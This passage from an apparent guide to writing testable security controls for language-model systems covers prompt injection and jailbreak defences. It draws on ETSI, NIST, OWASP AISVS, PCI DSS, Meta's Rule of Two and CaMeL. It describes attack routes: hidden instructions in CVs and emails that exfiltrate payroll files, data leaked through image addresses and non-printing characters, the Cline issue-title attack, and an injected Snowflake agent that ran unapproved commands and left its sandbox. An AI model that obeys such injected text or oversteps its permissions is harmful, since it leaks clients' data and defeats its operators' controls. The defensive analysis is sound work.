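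Paragraph 5 names data poisoning but not prompt injection or jailbreaks. Prompt injection arguably falls under the paragraph's reference to inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. Jailbreaks fit less well, because a customer typing into a shop's chatbot has permission to use it and may not count as an "unauthorised third party".

The Act treats CV screening as a high-risk use, so paragraph 5 will cover the recruiter's supplier once the high-risk duties take effect. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for those duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

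A control writer can make an outcome requirement attainable by setting a numerical limit, such as "hidden instructions shall change the result for at most 2% of test CVs". A supplier could meet this requirement and an assessor could check it, provided that the text also describes the test. A pass would then mean that a particular tester, with a stated number of attempts, succeeded no more often than the limit allows.

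### Requirements to have a safeguard

A requirement that names a specific measure is easy to write and assess. RAND, a US research organisation, lists one that reads "Implement strict input validation to filter harmful or sensitive data inputs", and links it to prompt injection among other threats. Strict validation works for a date of birth, which has a fixed format, but a CV can contain any sentence. "I meet every requirement for this post" could be a boast or an attempt to steer the model, and no format rule can distinguish the two. A company could still pass an assessment by limiting the type and length of the files it accepts and calling this input validation.

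The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has tried to make requirements for AI systems easier to test. Version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Level 1 requirements are for every AI system, Level 2 adds more for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and similar targets. The requirements begin with "Verify that", but an assessor can verify one only if the rest of the sentence describes something that can be checked.

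According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an April 2026 draft required organisations to treat all external input as untrusted and screen it with a set of detection rules or a classifier (requirement 2.1.1). It also required them to make system and developer messages override a user's instructions, even over many steps (requirement 2.1.2). An assessor can confirm that a classifier is running, but no developer can guarantee that a model will always rank instructions correctly.

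The post criticises 2.1.1 for setting neither a detection rate nor an acceptable rate of false alarms. A company could have met the requirement with Google's Model Armor, which made almost no difference in the static test by Nasr and colleagues. The post calls for a method that organisations could use to decide what is good enough for each control, rather than fixed thresholds imposed by OWASP.

Screening remains in the released version, at least for some inputs. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists a requirement to screen external tools' responses for indirect prompt injection before the model receives them. The requirement covers tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Beard works for LRQA, a firm that sells security assessments, and presents AISVS as a way to turn policy into evidence. For a screening requirement, though, that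 evidence may show only that the screen is switched on.

OWASP also maintains a research wiki with audit steps for each requirement, ratings of the available tools and notes on unsolved problems. Assessors can learn from it where detectors fall short. But the wiki only supplements the requirements, much like NIST's warning about scanners, which appears in the non-binding discussion of SI-3.

Better wording can give an assessor far more information than "have a detector". *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a partly Japanese edition of an AISVS working draft from March 2026, had several linked requirements for detecting malicious data. Organisations had to tune their detectors on clean and adversarial examples, measure and document false alarms, and respond to flagged inputs by blocking them, sending them to a person, or reducing what the system could do.

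The draft required testing against adaptive attacks only at Level 3, whereas OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. A typical commercial system could therefore have met its target without being tested against an attacker who knew its defences.

### Requirements to limit the effects

A requirement to limit effects assumes that the attacker has already deceived the model. OWASP recommends this assumption in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks security risks and gives advice on each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that, in OWASP's view, the most effective approach to prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go. The instruction boundary is the supposed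 line between instructions the model should follow and text it should only read.

The OWASP Top 10 is advice and contains no requirements that an assessor could check. If a contract requires "compliance with the OWASP Top 10", both parties have to guess what that means. The April draft of AISVS turned the same idea into a requirement that an assessor can check. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* reports that under requirement 9.6.4, application logic, and never the model, had to enforce access control. A company can build its system this way, and an assessor can verify it by reading the code.

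An assessor can test a limit on effects without writing a prompt that fools the model. The assessor replaces the model with a short script that issues the commands an attacker would want, such as opening another candidate's file, and checks which ones the rest of the system carries out. The result does not depend on how persuasive a prompt is or how well the current model resists it, so it remains valid when a better attacking model appears.

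Programmers can still get the limit wrong. In March 2026 the security firm PromptArmor found that instructions hidden in a file could make an agent from Snowflake, a data company, run commands without the required approval. The code that checked commands did not look inside one type of shell expression. The agent then left its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and downloaded malware. A pass therefore means that the assessor found no route to the listed effects, though a mistake in the code may leave one open. Programmers can fix such mistakes once they know of them, and *The First Real Standard for AI Security* reports that Snowflake fixed its flaw.

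The list is also limited because it covers only the effects its author thought of, and because ordinary code can block an action but not an inflated score or a harmful answer.

Control writers should also be careful when they copy OWASP's headings, because a requirement under "prompt injection" may cover two threats that need different safeguards. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten risks, which include data and model poisoning but not jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's definition of prompt injection covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks.

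### What OWASP's incident data can tell a control writer

For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

According to OWASP, "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This explanation may be right, but the numbers would also be low if few attackers tried injection, or if victims never noticed it. Some of the gap may come from how people classify incidents.

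One attack can fit several risk categories. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated that an attacker could compromise releases of Cline, an AI programming tool, through a crafted title on a GitHub issue, a public bug report. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security*, the model that sorted these reports followed the instructions in the title and installed a malicious package, which led to the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A database could reasonably file this attack under prompt injection, supply chain risk or excessive agency.

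Excessive agency is OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking in 2026. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

A low incident count is a poor reason to leave prompt injection out of a catalog, and it can't be used to estimate how often a given company will face an attack. But the stronger evidence on excessive agency favours limits on permissions, which would have reduced the damage at Cline regardless of how anyone classified the attack.

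### Requirements to keep records and to disclose

A process requirement obliges an organisation to do some work and usually to keep proof of it. Under ETSI's provision 5.1.2-1, developers or operators who are deciding whether to create an AI system must document the need for it, its security risks and their strategies for mitigating those risks. This raises David C's question, whether the task is a good use for a language model at all, while the organisation can still decide not to create the system.

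Provision 5.2.3-2 requires an operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, for instance by showing that there was no other supplier. The operator also needs a risk assessment and mitigating controls. Provision 5.4.1-1.1 requires developers who cannot provide security updates to have contingency plans. This requirement suits flaws that nobody knows how to patch.

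Any organisation can meet requirements like these. An assessor can check dates, signatures and contents, but will find it harder to fail an organisation for reaching a bad conclusion. A hospital that carefully assesses the risk of injection and one that writes "risk accepted" under every heading may both have the required document. A process requirement is stronger when it also specifies what the organisation must do with the results. In the March draft of AISVS, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* required organisations to run a set of jailbreak tests on every model update, but flagging a worse result was a separate requirement at a higher level.

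Disclosure is the only requirement written specifically for problems without a solution. Under ETSI's provision 5.1.3-2, developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must inform the system operators, who must then inform end-users. The notice "should" describe the risks, their possible effects and what the recipient can do about them.

Because this last part is only a recommendation, a developer could comply with one sentence saying its model may be vulnerable to prompt injection. The recruiter would learn more from a notice saying that hidden text changed the scores of 30 of 100 test CVs, and that the supplier advises having a person read every CV the system recommends. A writer who wants the notice to include these details has to make them compulsory.

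The chain also leaves out some of the people affected. The recruiter's staff are end-users of the CV scorer, but a candidate who loses an interview to someone who cheated is not, and ETSI does not require anyone to tell her. In a jailbreak, the end-user who receives the notice may be the attacker.

Disclosure matters most to companies that rent access to someone else's model. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* notes that these companies cannot inspect the training data or the model itself, and can address many of the risks only through their contracts. It says AISVS should therefore separate the controls a company implements from those its provider must implement.

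Someone must also act on the information. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group for cloud security, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Its *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* direct auditors to review a customer's own assessments for residual risks, including those "not fully mitigated by providers". Together with a duty like ETSI's, this check would connect the developer's warning to a decision by the customer. However, the auditor would check only that the customer had considered the risk, and the customer might have decided to do nothing.

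### What ETSI requires and what it only recommends

ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Of the 72 numbered provisions in the AI standard, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should" and four use both.

| Subject | Provisions | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Threats and risk management | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
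| Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The recommendations mostly cover work that would show whether a system withstands attacks. Operators must test a system before deploying it and keep logs, but hiring independent testers and analysing the logs are optional. The statement that risk remains is attached to a recommendation, so operators have no duty to estimate or record that risk.

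The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but no provision names it. The threat-modelling recommendation in 5.1.3-1 gives data poisoning and two privacy attacks as examples. An organisation that reads only the provisions could produce a conforming threat model without considering text hidden in a CV. An overlay or contract based on this standard should name the attacks and change "should" to "shall" wherever its author depends on the result.

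### Blanks that the organisation fills in

NIST calls the values that its catalog leaves open "organization-defined parameters". Some are blanks, such as the time limit for installing updates in SI-2. Others are choices from a list, such as "protect against" or "limit" in SC-5. Parameters let a hospital and a small office use the same control, but they also let the organisation under assessment decide part of what it must do to pass.

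The simplest mistake is to fill a blank with a word that has no definite meaning, as Tarleton State University did with its "reasonable" threshold for blocking traffic. A catalog's wording can lead to the same mistake. Under requirement C9.4.3 in AISVS 1.0, the assessor verifies that AI agents' credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". OWASP sets no maximum interval, so replacing them every ten years would count as a defined schedule.

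A numeric limit can be just as loose if the requirement doesn't specify the test. If a bank requires an attack success rate below 1%, GPT-5.6 Sol meets the limit on OpenAI's figure for direct attacks but not on Gray Swan's figure for indirect attacks. An organisation can also run the test first and then set the limit just above its system's result.

Some parameters are hard to spot because no bracket marks them. ETSI asks for "proportionate" protections for confidential training data and lets operators apply their "corporate risk tolerance". An assessor has to ask what these words mean at each organisation. A bracketed blank is better because the organisation has to write an answer that others can challenge.

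The phrase "no measurable robustness loss across releases", from *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, also leaves a parameter unstated, because whether a loss is measurable depends on the size of the test. Suppose attacks succeeded 10 times in 100 against the old release and 15 times in 100 against the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the supplier could claim no measurable loss. With 100 and 150 successes in 1,000 attempts each, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. A supplier can therefore pass more easily by testing less. The phrase also sets no starting level, so a model that was weak in its first release can stay weak and still pass.

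For the CV scorer, a requirement with its blanks filled in might read as follows, with the parameters in brackets:

"No more than [2%] of [300] different test CVs shall get an interview because of hidden instructions. The tester shall be [independent of the supplier], shall know which safeguards are in use, and may submit up to [5] versions of each CV. The supplier shall repeat the test [before every model change and at least every six months]."

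The limit of five versions suits a job candidate. For a public chatbot, the number would have to be much higher.

The author must also specify whether 2% refers to the test result or to the true rate behind it. Six successes in 300 are exactly 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.9%, at 95% confidence. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the tester could succeed with at most one CV in 300. If the author doesn't specify which is meant and the tester succeeds with five, the supplier will claim a pass and a strict assessor will record a failure.

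An overlay's author can prevent much of this by setting values in advance, or by setting a maximum and letting organisations choose a stricter value. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can set parameters, select and modify controls, and add guidance.

NIST has been working on such overlays for AI since 2025 but has made little progress on language models. The project, described in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. It is now called COSIS because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone searching for the overlays needs both names.

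NIST plans five overlays, one each for predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, developers, and generative systems such as assistants. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. The project's page, last updated on the day of the renaming, lists no draft for generative systems or agents, the types most exposed to prompt injection.

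The predictive outline may only partly help the recruiter. NIST gives reviewing CVs as an example of predictive AI, but describes that category in terms of statistical analysis of past data. A CV scorer built on a language model uses generative technology for a predictive task, so its operator would need controls from both overlays. Until NIST publishes the generative overlay, a control writer who works from SP 800-53 has to choose the controls and fill in the values without it.

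### The five forms compared

| Form | Example | Can an organisation meet it? | What can an assessor test? | What does a pass mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | ETSI 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Not if every attack has to fail; yes if the text sets a rate and a test | Whether chosen attacks succeed, and how often | The tester's attacks stayed within the limit |
| Measure | RAND: strict input validation | Yes | Whether the safeguard runs, and on which inputs | The safeguard is in place; its effect is unknown unless the text also requires a test |
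| Limit on effects | AISVS draft 9.6.4: application logic enforces access control | Yes for actions; rarely for harm in the model's answer | The code, the permissions, and what happens when a script replaces the model | The assessor found no route to the listed effects |
| Process or record | ETSI 5.1.2-1: document the risks before deciding to build | Yes | Whether the work took place and the record is complete | The organisation did the work, whatever it concluded |
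| Disclosure | ETSI 5.1.3-2: report unresolved threats | Yes | Who received the notice, and what it contained | The recipients know about a threat that is still there |

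## Prompt injection: limiting what a deceived system can do

An accountancy firm gives its staff an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads email from clients and strangers, searches the firm's client files and sends messages. One large client has included the requirement "The assistant shall prevent prompt injection" in its contract with the firm. An attacker sends the firm an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to find the latest payroll file and send it to him.

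No supplier can promise that the model will ignore that line, so the firm cannot meet the clause as written. But it can set up the assistant so that the payroll file stays inside the firm even when the model follows it. To satisfy the contract, the firm then has to persuade the client's assessor to accept this setup as a substitute for prevention. Auditors call such a substitute a compensating control.

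### What a compensating control must show

NIST's glossary defines *compensating controls* as controls that an organisation uses in place of those in NIST's baselines and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". The definition doesn't include a way to judge whether protection is comparable.

The payment card industry has more detailed rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle card data. A company may use a compensating control only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint stops it from meeting a requirement as stated. The control must then:

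- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
- provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the requirement addresses;
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements;
- address any additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement;
- work now and in the future, since it cannot make up for a task that the company missed in the past.

Two examples in the standard show what "above and beyond" means. A company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot offer its rules on password complexity and lockouts as compensation, because the standard already requires those rules and they don't stop anyone from intercepting a password. A company waiting for a vendor to release a security update could compensate by separating parts of its network, letting only the devices that need the vulnerable interface connect to it, and monitoring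 all traffic to that interface.

The company fills out a worksheet with the constraint, the objective of the original control, the compensating control, the added risk, and how it tested and will maintain the compensating control. The assessor evaluates that control again at every annual assessment.

The accountancy firm could fill in most of that worksheet, but it would have trouble showing "a similar level of defence". When a company uses a substitute for a security update, an assessor can compare it with what the update would do. Nobody has ever had a control that prevents prompt injection, so the assessor would have nothing to compare the firm's substitute with.

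Suppose the client and the firm agree in writing, on the worksheet's line for the objective, that the clause is there to keep client files away from outsiders. A restriction in ordinary code can achieve that, and an assessor can test it. The restriction does not help if the client also wants accurate summaries of its emails, so the two parties need to settle the objective before they discuss safeguards.

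PCI DSS has another option that starts from the objective, the customized approach. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, compensating controls are for companies that cannot meet a requirement, while the customized approach is for companies that choose to meet its objective in another way. Under the latter, the company designs its own control, analyses the risk and tests the control, and the assessor then devises further tests. Under either option, an assessor who helped to design or implement a control may not assess it.

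The writer of a new control has no reason to rely on compensating controls for prompt injection. These are exceptions for the few organisations with an unusual constraint, and if every organisation needs one, the requirement is wrong. NIST also defines a compensating control as a replacement for a baseline control, and its baselines contain no requirement to prevent prompt injection. The writer should instead require a limit on what a deceived system can do, and leave compensating controls to organisations like the accountancy firm, which are bound by a "shall prevent" requirement that someone else wrote.

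### Least privilege and borrowed privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions the job requires. NIST's catalog covers it in control AC-6, and ETSI applies it to AI systems in provision 5.1.2-6.

David C suggests judging permissions by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, because an attacker who deceives the model can use them. The accountancy firm can review its tool list this way. The assistant never needs to delete email, so the firm removes that permission. The search tool covers a spreadsheet of bank passwords, so the firm moves the spreadsheet elsewhere. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* likewise advise against trusting AI systems with "high-impact secrets or unprotected sensitive data".

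An attacker who injects text cannot use a permission that the assistant lacks, and removing surplus permissions does not hinder the staff. But the assistant needs to read email, search files and send messages to do its job, and those permissions are enough for an attacker to steal the payroll file. A login check would not stop the theft either, because the assistant uses a genuine account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized".

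Least privilege is also a weak candidate for a compensating control, because an organisation that has to follow AC-6 or ETSI's provision would be offering something it is already required to do, like the company with its password rules.

A stricter idea is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. David C takes this idea from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once the assistant opens a stranger's email, it may not search the firm's files or write in an employee's name, because the stranger may not do those things. This would stop the payroll theft, whatever instructions the hidden line contained.

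To apply the rule, the firm has to know who wrote each piece of text. If an employee forwards a stranger's email, the message comes from a colleague, but the stranger wrote the hidden line inside it. The assistant may also save a note about the email and read it a week later. The code therefore has to track each text's author through forwarding and storage, and give any session that mixes several people's text the lowest privileges held by any of them.

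The rule also blocks some useful work. If a client asks what she owed in tax last year, an assistant with her privileges can't look up the answer, because she can't see the firm's files. The firm could relax the rule by giving the assistant access to only that client's files.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a simpler restriction to a whole session, meaning the period in which a model works with the same accumulated text. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

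- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

The accountancy firm's assistant has all three properties. Meta describes how to remove each one from a similar email agent. Without [A], the agent reads email only from trusted senders, so it would be of little use to a firm that wants help with mail from the public. Without [B], it has no access to sensitive data, so the firm would lose the file search. Without [C], it can read and search, but it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

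An agent may also change configuration during a session. The firm's assistant could start with email and sending enabled, then permanently lose the ability to send when it opens the first client file. A task that needs all three properties at once should not run without supervision.

The rule is easy to remember and an assessor can check it from a list of tools, but the exception for trusted recipients leaves a gap. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an attacker may want to reach those recipients. The attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. No data would leave the firm, but the colleague would receive a request that seems to come from someone they trust.

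Meta lists several limits. The rule does not stop an injection from putting false information in the agent's answer, and a user may approve a bad action without reading it. It also works poorly for background processes, because nobody is there to approve their actions. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Six ways to build the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go into more detail, describing six design patterns meant to stop untrusted text from triggering a consequential action, even if the text deceives the model that reads it. An agent built this way can no longer attempt every task a user might think of.

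| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the user's own request | Summaries, and any request missing from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of a message | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the model finds |
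| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that do not split into small, restricted answers |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces | A main model that can react to what the text says |
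| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the values that the program handles | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the model chose first | Replies that draw on details of the original prompt |

In the dual LLM pattern, the main model works with outside text without seeing it. If it needs an address from an email, a second model finds the address and ordinary code stores it under a name such as `$VAR$`. The main model can then tell the code to send a message to `$VAR$`, and the code fills in the address.

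Map-reduce gives the clearest limit on harm. Suppose the accountancy firm wants to collect this month's invoices from a folder. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the copy reading it wrongly answer "yes", but its author could have got the same result by sending a real invoice. The file can't affect the other copies or add a recipient to the email that follows.

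Plan-then-execute fixes which actions an assistant takes, but an attacker can still influence the inputs to those actions. For example, an employee might tell the assistant, "Reply to this client with the information she asks for." The assistant plans to read the email, search the files and send a reply. An attacker who controls the client's mailbox doesn't need to change these steps, only what the assistant searches for.

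Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this attack in their study of an email assistant. A hidden instruction could make the assistant look up additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply using non-printing characters, which the employee would not see. The dual LLM pattern does not solve this problem, because the model that drafts the reply has read the attacker's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still expect both patterns to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because outside text should rarely decide which actions it takes.

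### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, deals with this weakness by also controlling where data may go. It builds on the code-then-execute pattern. For the employee's request above, the program might look like this:

```
mail  = email.open(selected)
topic = quarantined("Which document does she want?", mail)
file  = files.search(topic)
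email.send(to=mail.sender, body=file)
```

1. A privileged model sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line and labels the email as coming from outside.
3. A quarantined model without tools reads the email. It obeys the hidden line and answers "March payroll". The interpreter labels that answer as derived from the outside email.
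4. The search finds the payroll file, and the interpreter attaches a label that lists who may read it.
5. Before the last line runs, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's policy. The recipient is not among the file's permitted readers, so the message is never sent.

The attack deceived a model in step 3 but failed in step 5. Under plan-then-execute alone, the same program would have sent the file.

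CaMeL depends on correct labels and policies. If the firm has marked the payroll file as readable by anyone, the interpreter will let the assistant send it to the attacker. The attacker can also influence values within the limits of the policy. For example, he might have the assistant send the client her 2024 tax return when she asked for the 2025 one.

CaMeL also takes work to run. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that two benchmarks did not describe these formats. The researchers had to add the formats to every tool description before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools, though an organisation would have to update the descriptions whenever a supplier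 changed its software.

CaMeL was also much slower than filters and prompt-based defences in *ToolFence*'s (2026) tests on AgentDojo, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

Some requests don't suit a defence that writes the program before reading outside content. If an employee says, "Do whatever this client asks," the program depends on what the client's email says. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the choice to outside content. Defences that constrain an agent's actions need a clear statement of which actions the user intended.

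The same tests give some support to this family of defences. Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on GPT-4o mini. When the attacks adapted, their success rates rose against all five except Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls according to the user's request. But Ma and colleagues found that most defences were either insecure or considerably reduced the system's usefulness. Before choosing a design, the accountancy firm should try it on a week of its own ordinary requests.

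### From "shall prevent" to five testable clauses

Suppose the firm decides against CaMeL because it has nobody to label thousands of files, and instead chooses a version of Meta's rule without [C]. In a session where the assistant reads outside email, it may also search files, but it can only produce a draft, which the employee sends from an ordinary mail program. The assistant can still send messages in sessions that contain no outside text, so staff can use it for internal messages.

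The firm and its client could then replace "The assistant shall prevent prompt injection" with these clauses. Brackets mark the values they have to agree on.

**1. No sending, sharing or deleting data, or contacting outside servers, after reading outside text.** "Once the assistant has read text that someone outside the firm could have written, ordinary code shall refuse, for the rest of the session, every command that sends, shares or deletes data or contacts an outside server."

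To test this control, the assessor replaces the model with a script, loads an outside email and has the script issue every command on the tool list. He repeats this with an email a colleague forwarded, a document a client uploaded and a note the assistant saved in an earlier session. The firm fails if any forbidden command runs.

**2. One client's files at a time.** "The assistant shall be able to open only the files of the client the employee selected before the assistant read any outside text."

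In the test, the script requests the files of [three] other clients by name, both through the search tool and as attachments in staff mailboxes. The firm fails if the script receives any of these files.

**3. Drafts contain no hidden content.** "Drafts and answers shall contain only visible plain text. The program that displays them shall not load images or make links clickable."

In the test, the script puts a unique number into a link, an image address and a string of non-printing characters. The assessor opens the draft, inspects its characters and searches the network records for the number. The firm fails if the number remains hidden in the draft or reaches an outside server.

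**4. New permissions need new tests.** "No new tool, data source or permission shall be active until the firm has repeated the tests for clauses 1 to 3 with it."

To test this control, the assessor compares the assistant's current permissions with the list from the last round of tests. The control fails if any added permission has no test record.

**5. Measuring the remaining risk.** "Every [six months], the supplier shall hide instructions in [200] different test emails and tell the firm and the client how many summaries and drafts the instructions changed."

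*Test:* The assessor checks the record and the notices, then repeats [20] of the test emails on the current version.

The firm could pass the first four tests even with a model that obeys every hidden instruction. The fifth test covers the harm that the code cannot prevent. It sets no maximum because the firm's client may prefer a known error rate to an arbitrary limit, though a stricter client could add a maximum.

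The firm gives up automatic replies to outsiders, and an employee who sends a draft without reading it could still pass on something he shouldn't. A requirement for human approval has to cover that risk separately.

If the client refuses to change the contract, the firm can use the same clauses on a compensating control worksheet. The constraint is that no known technique prevents injection, and the objective is to keep client files from outsiders. Clause 5 addresses the added risk, the test results provide the validation, and clause 4 covers maintenance.

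### A filter compared with a closed channel

The firm's supplier might offer a filter instead. In this hypothetical example, attackers send 1,000 malicious emails, of which 20% deceive the model without the filter and 2% deceive it with the filter. Each email that deceives the model causes it to try to send a client file to the attacker.

| Safeguard | Attacks that deceive the model | Files that leave the firm |
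|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Filter | 20 | 20 |
| No outbound channel | 200 | 0 |
| Filter and no outbound channel | 20 | 0 |
| No sending tool, but the mail program still loads images | 200 | Up to 200 |

The filter stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but 20 files still leak. The firm may lose its client over just one payroll file. The 2% success rate could also rise if the attackers adapted to the filter.

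Even with the channel closed, the filter is worth having if it blocks little legitimate mail, because it reduces the number of emails that can distort a summary or a draft from 200 to 20.

By itself, though, the filter should not count as a compensating control for "shall prevent prompt injection". If the objective is to keep client files inside the firm, a safeguard that lets 20 of them out does not meet it. The filter might not go "above and beyond" either, since OWASP's AISVS already requires screening some inputs. The validation recorded on the worksheet could also rest on old attacks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

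A filter can be part of a compensating control. In the example of the missing security update, the PCI Security Standards Council combines monitoring with two measures that restrict access to the flaw. An assessor who sees only monitoring on a worksheet should ask for the other measures.

### Second routes and growing permissions

The last row of the table describes the most likely way for a closed channel to fail. The firm removes the sending tool, but the attacker has the assistant put an image in its draft, with payroll figures in the image's web address. When the employee opens the draft, his mail program requests the image, which sends the figures to the attacker's server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list images and links among the known ways to extract data from a chatbot. Closing most of the routes may achieve very little, since attackers can all move to any route left open.

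The assistant may also be able to reach the same data by another route. The firm might block the payroll folder but forget that the payroll clerk emails the same file to a partner every month, so the assistant finds it in the partner's mailbox. The test for clause 2 therefore includes attachments, and a clause should name the data it protects as well as the folder where the data is supposed to be.

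Permissions tend to grow after an assessment. Say the firm passes in January and connects a calendar in May so that the assistant can propose meetings. The assistant can now send invitations to outside addresses, with several pages of text in the description field. This way of sending out files is easy to overlook. If clause 1 had prohibited only the email tool, the assistant would once again have an outbound channel, and the January report would still describe that channel as closed.

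PCI DSS requires companies to keep compensating controls effective between annual assessments, but the software may gain new tools every few months, so clause 4 ties the tests to changes in the system. An assessor can check compliance by examining both the permission list and the assistant's actions. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guidance on AI security, recommends recording whether the system permitted or denied each action, in storage that the agent cannot modify. If the accountancy firm's records showed that the system permitted a calendar invitation after the assistant had read outside email in the same session, the assessor would know that clause 1 had failed.

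OWASP also advises organisations to have a way to contain an agent without the agent's cooperation, for instance by revoking its credentials. For the firm, that means an administrator can disable the calendar connection directly. Telling the assistant to stop sending invitations would only add another instruction that an attacker's email could override.

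## Jailbreaks: raising the attacker's effort and responding to success

Limits on tools protected the accountancy firm's payroll file, but they do little against a jailbreaker, who is the user and often wants only the model's answer.

They still have some use when the model works as an agent. For example, a provider can keep a coding agent off the internet so that nobody can use it to attack a company's network directly. But the user can still copy the attack code the agent writes and run it on their own computer.

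A control on jailbreaks has to address who can use the model, how much work a jailbreak takes, and how long it keeps working after someone reports it.

### What a provider can do

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the models to refuse. On the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is producing it. Other systems scan certain conversations in real time or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

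OpenAI concentrates these safeguards on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also inconvenience some legitimate users, so OpenAI lets those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Account suspension works by slowing an attacker down. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would hinder them. This is a hypothesis, and it assumes the attacker can't just open another account. A requirement to suspend accounts is weak unless the provider also checks who is opening new ones.

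A provider can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers it has vetted. OpenAI does this for some biological and cyber capabilities. Anthropic limits Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model behind Fable 5, to approved US organisations. A provider can also run a bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report jailbreaks.

Nearly all of these measures depend on the provider running the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy without the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer cannot recall or patch those copies.

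### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

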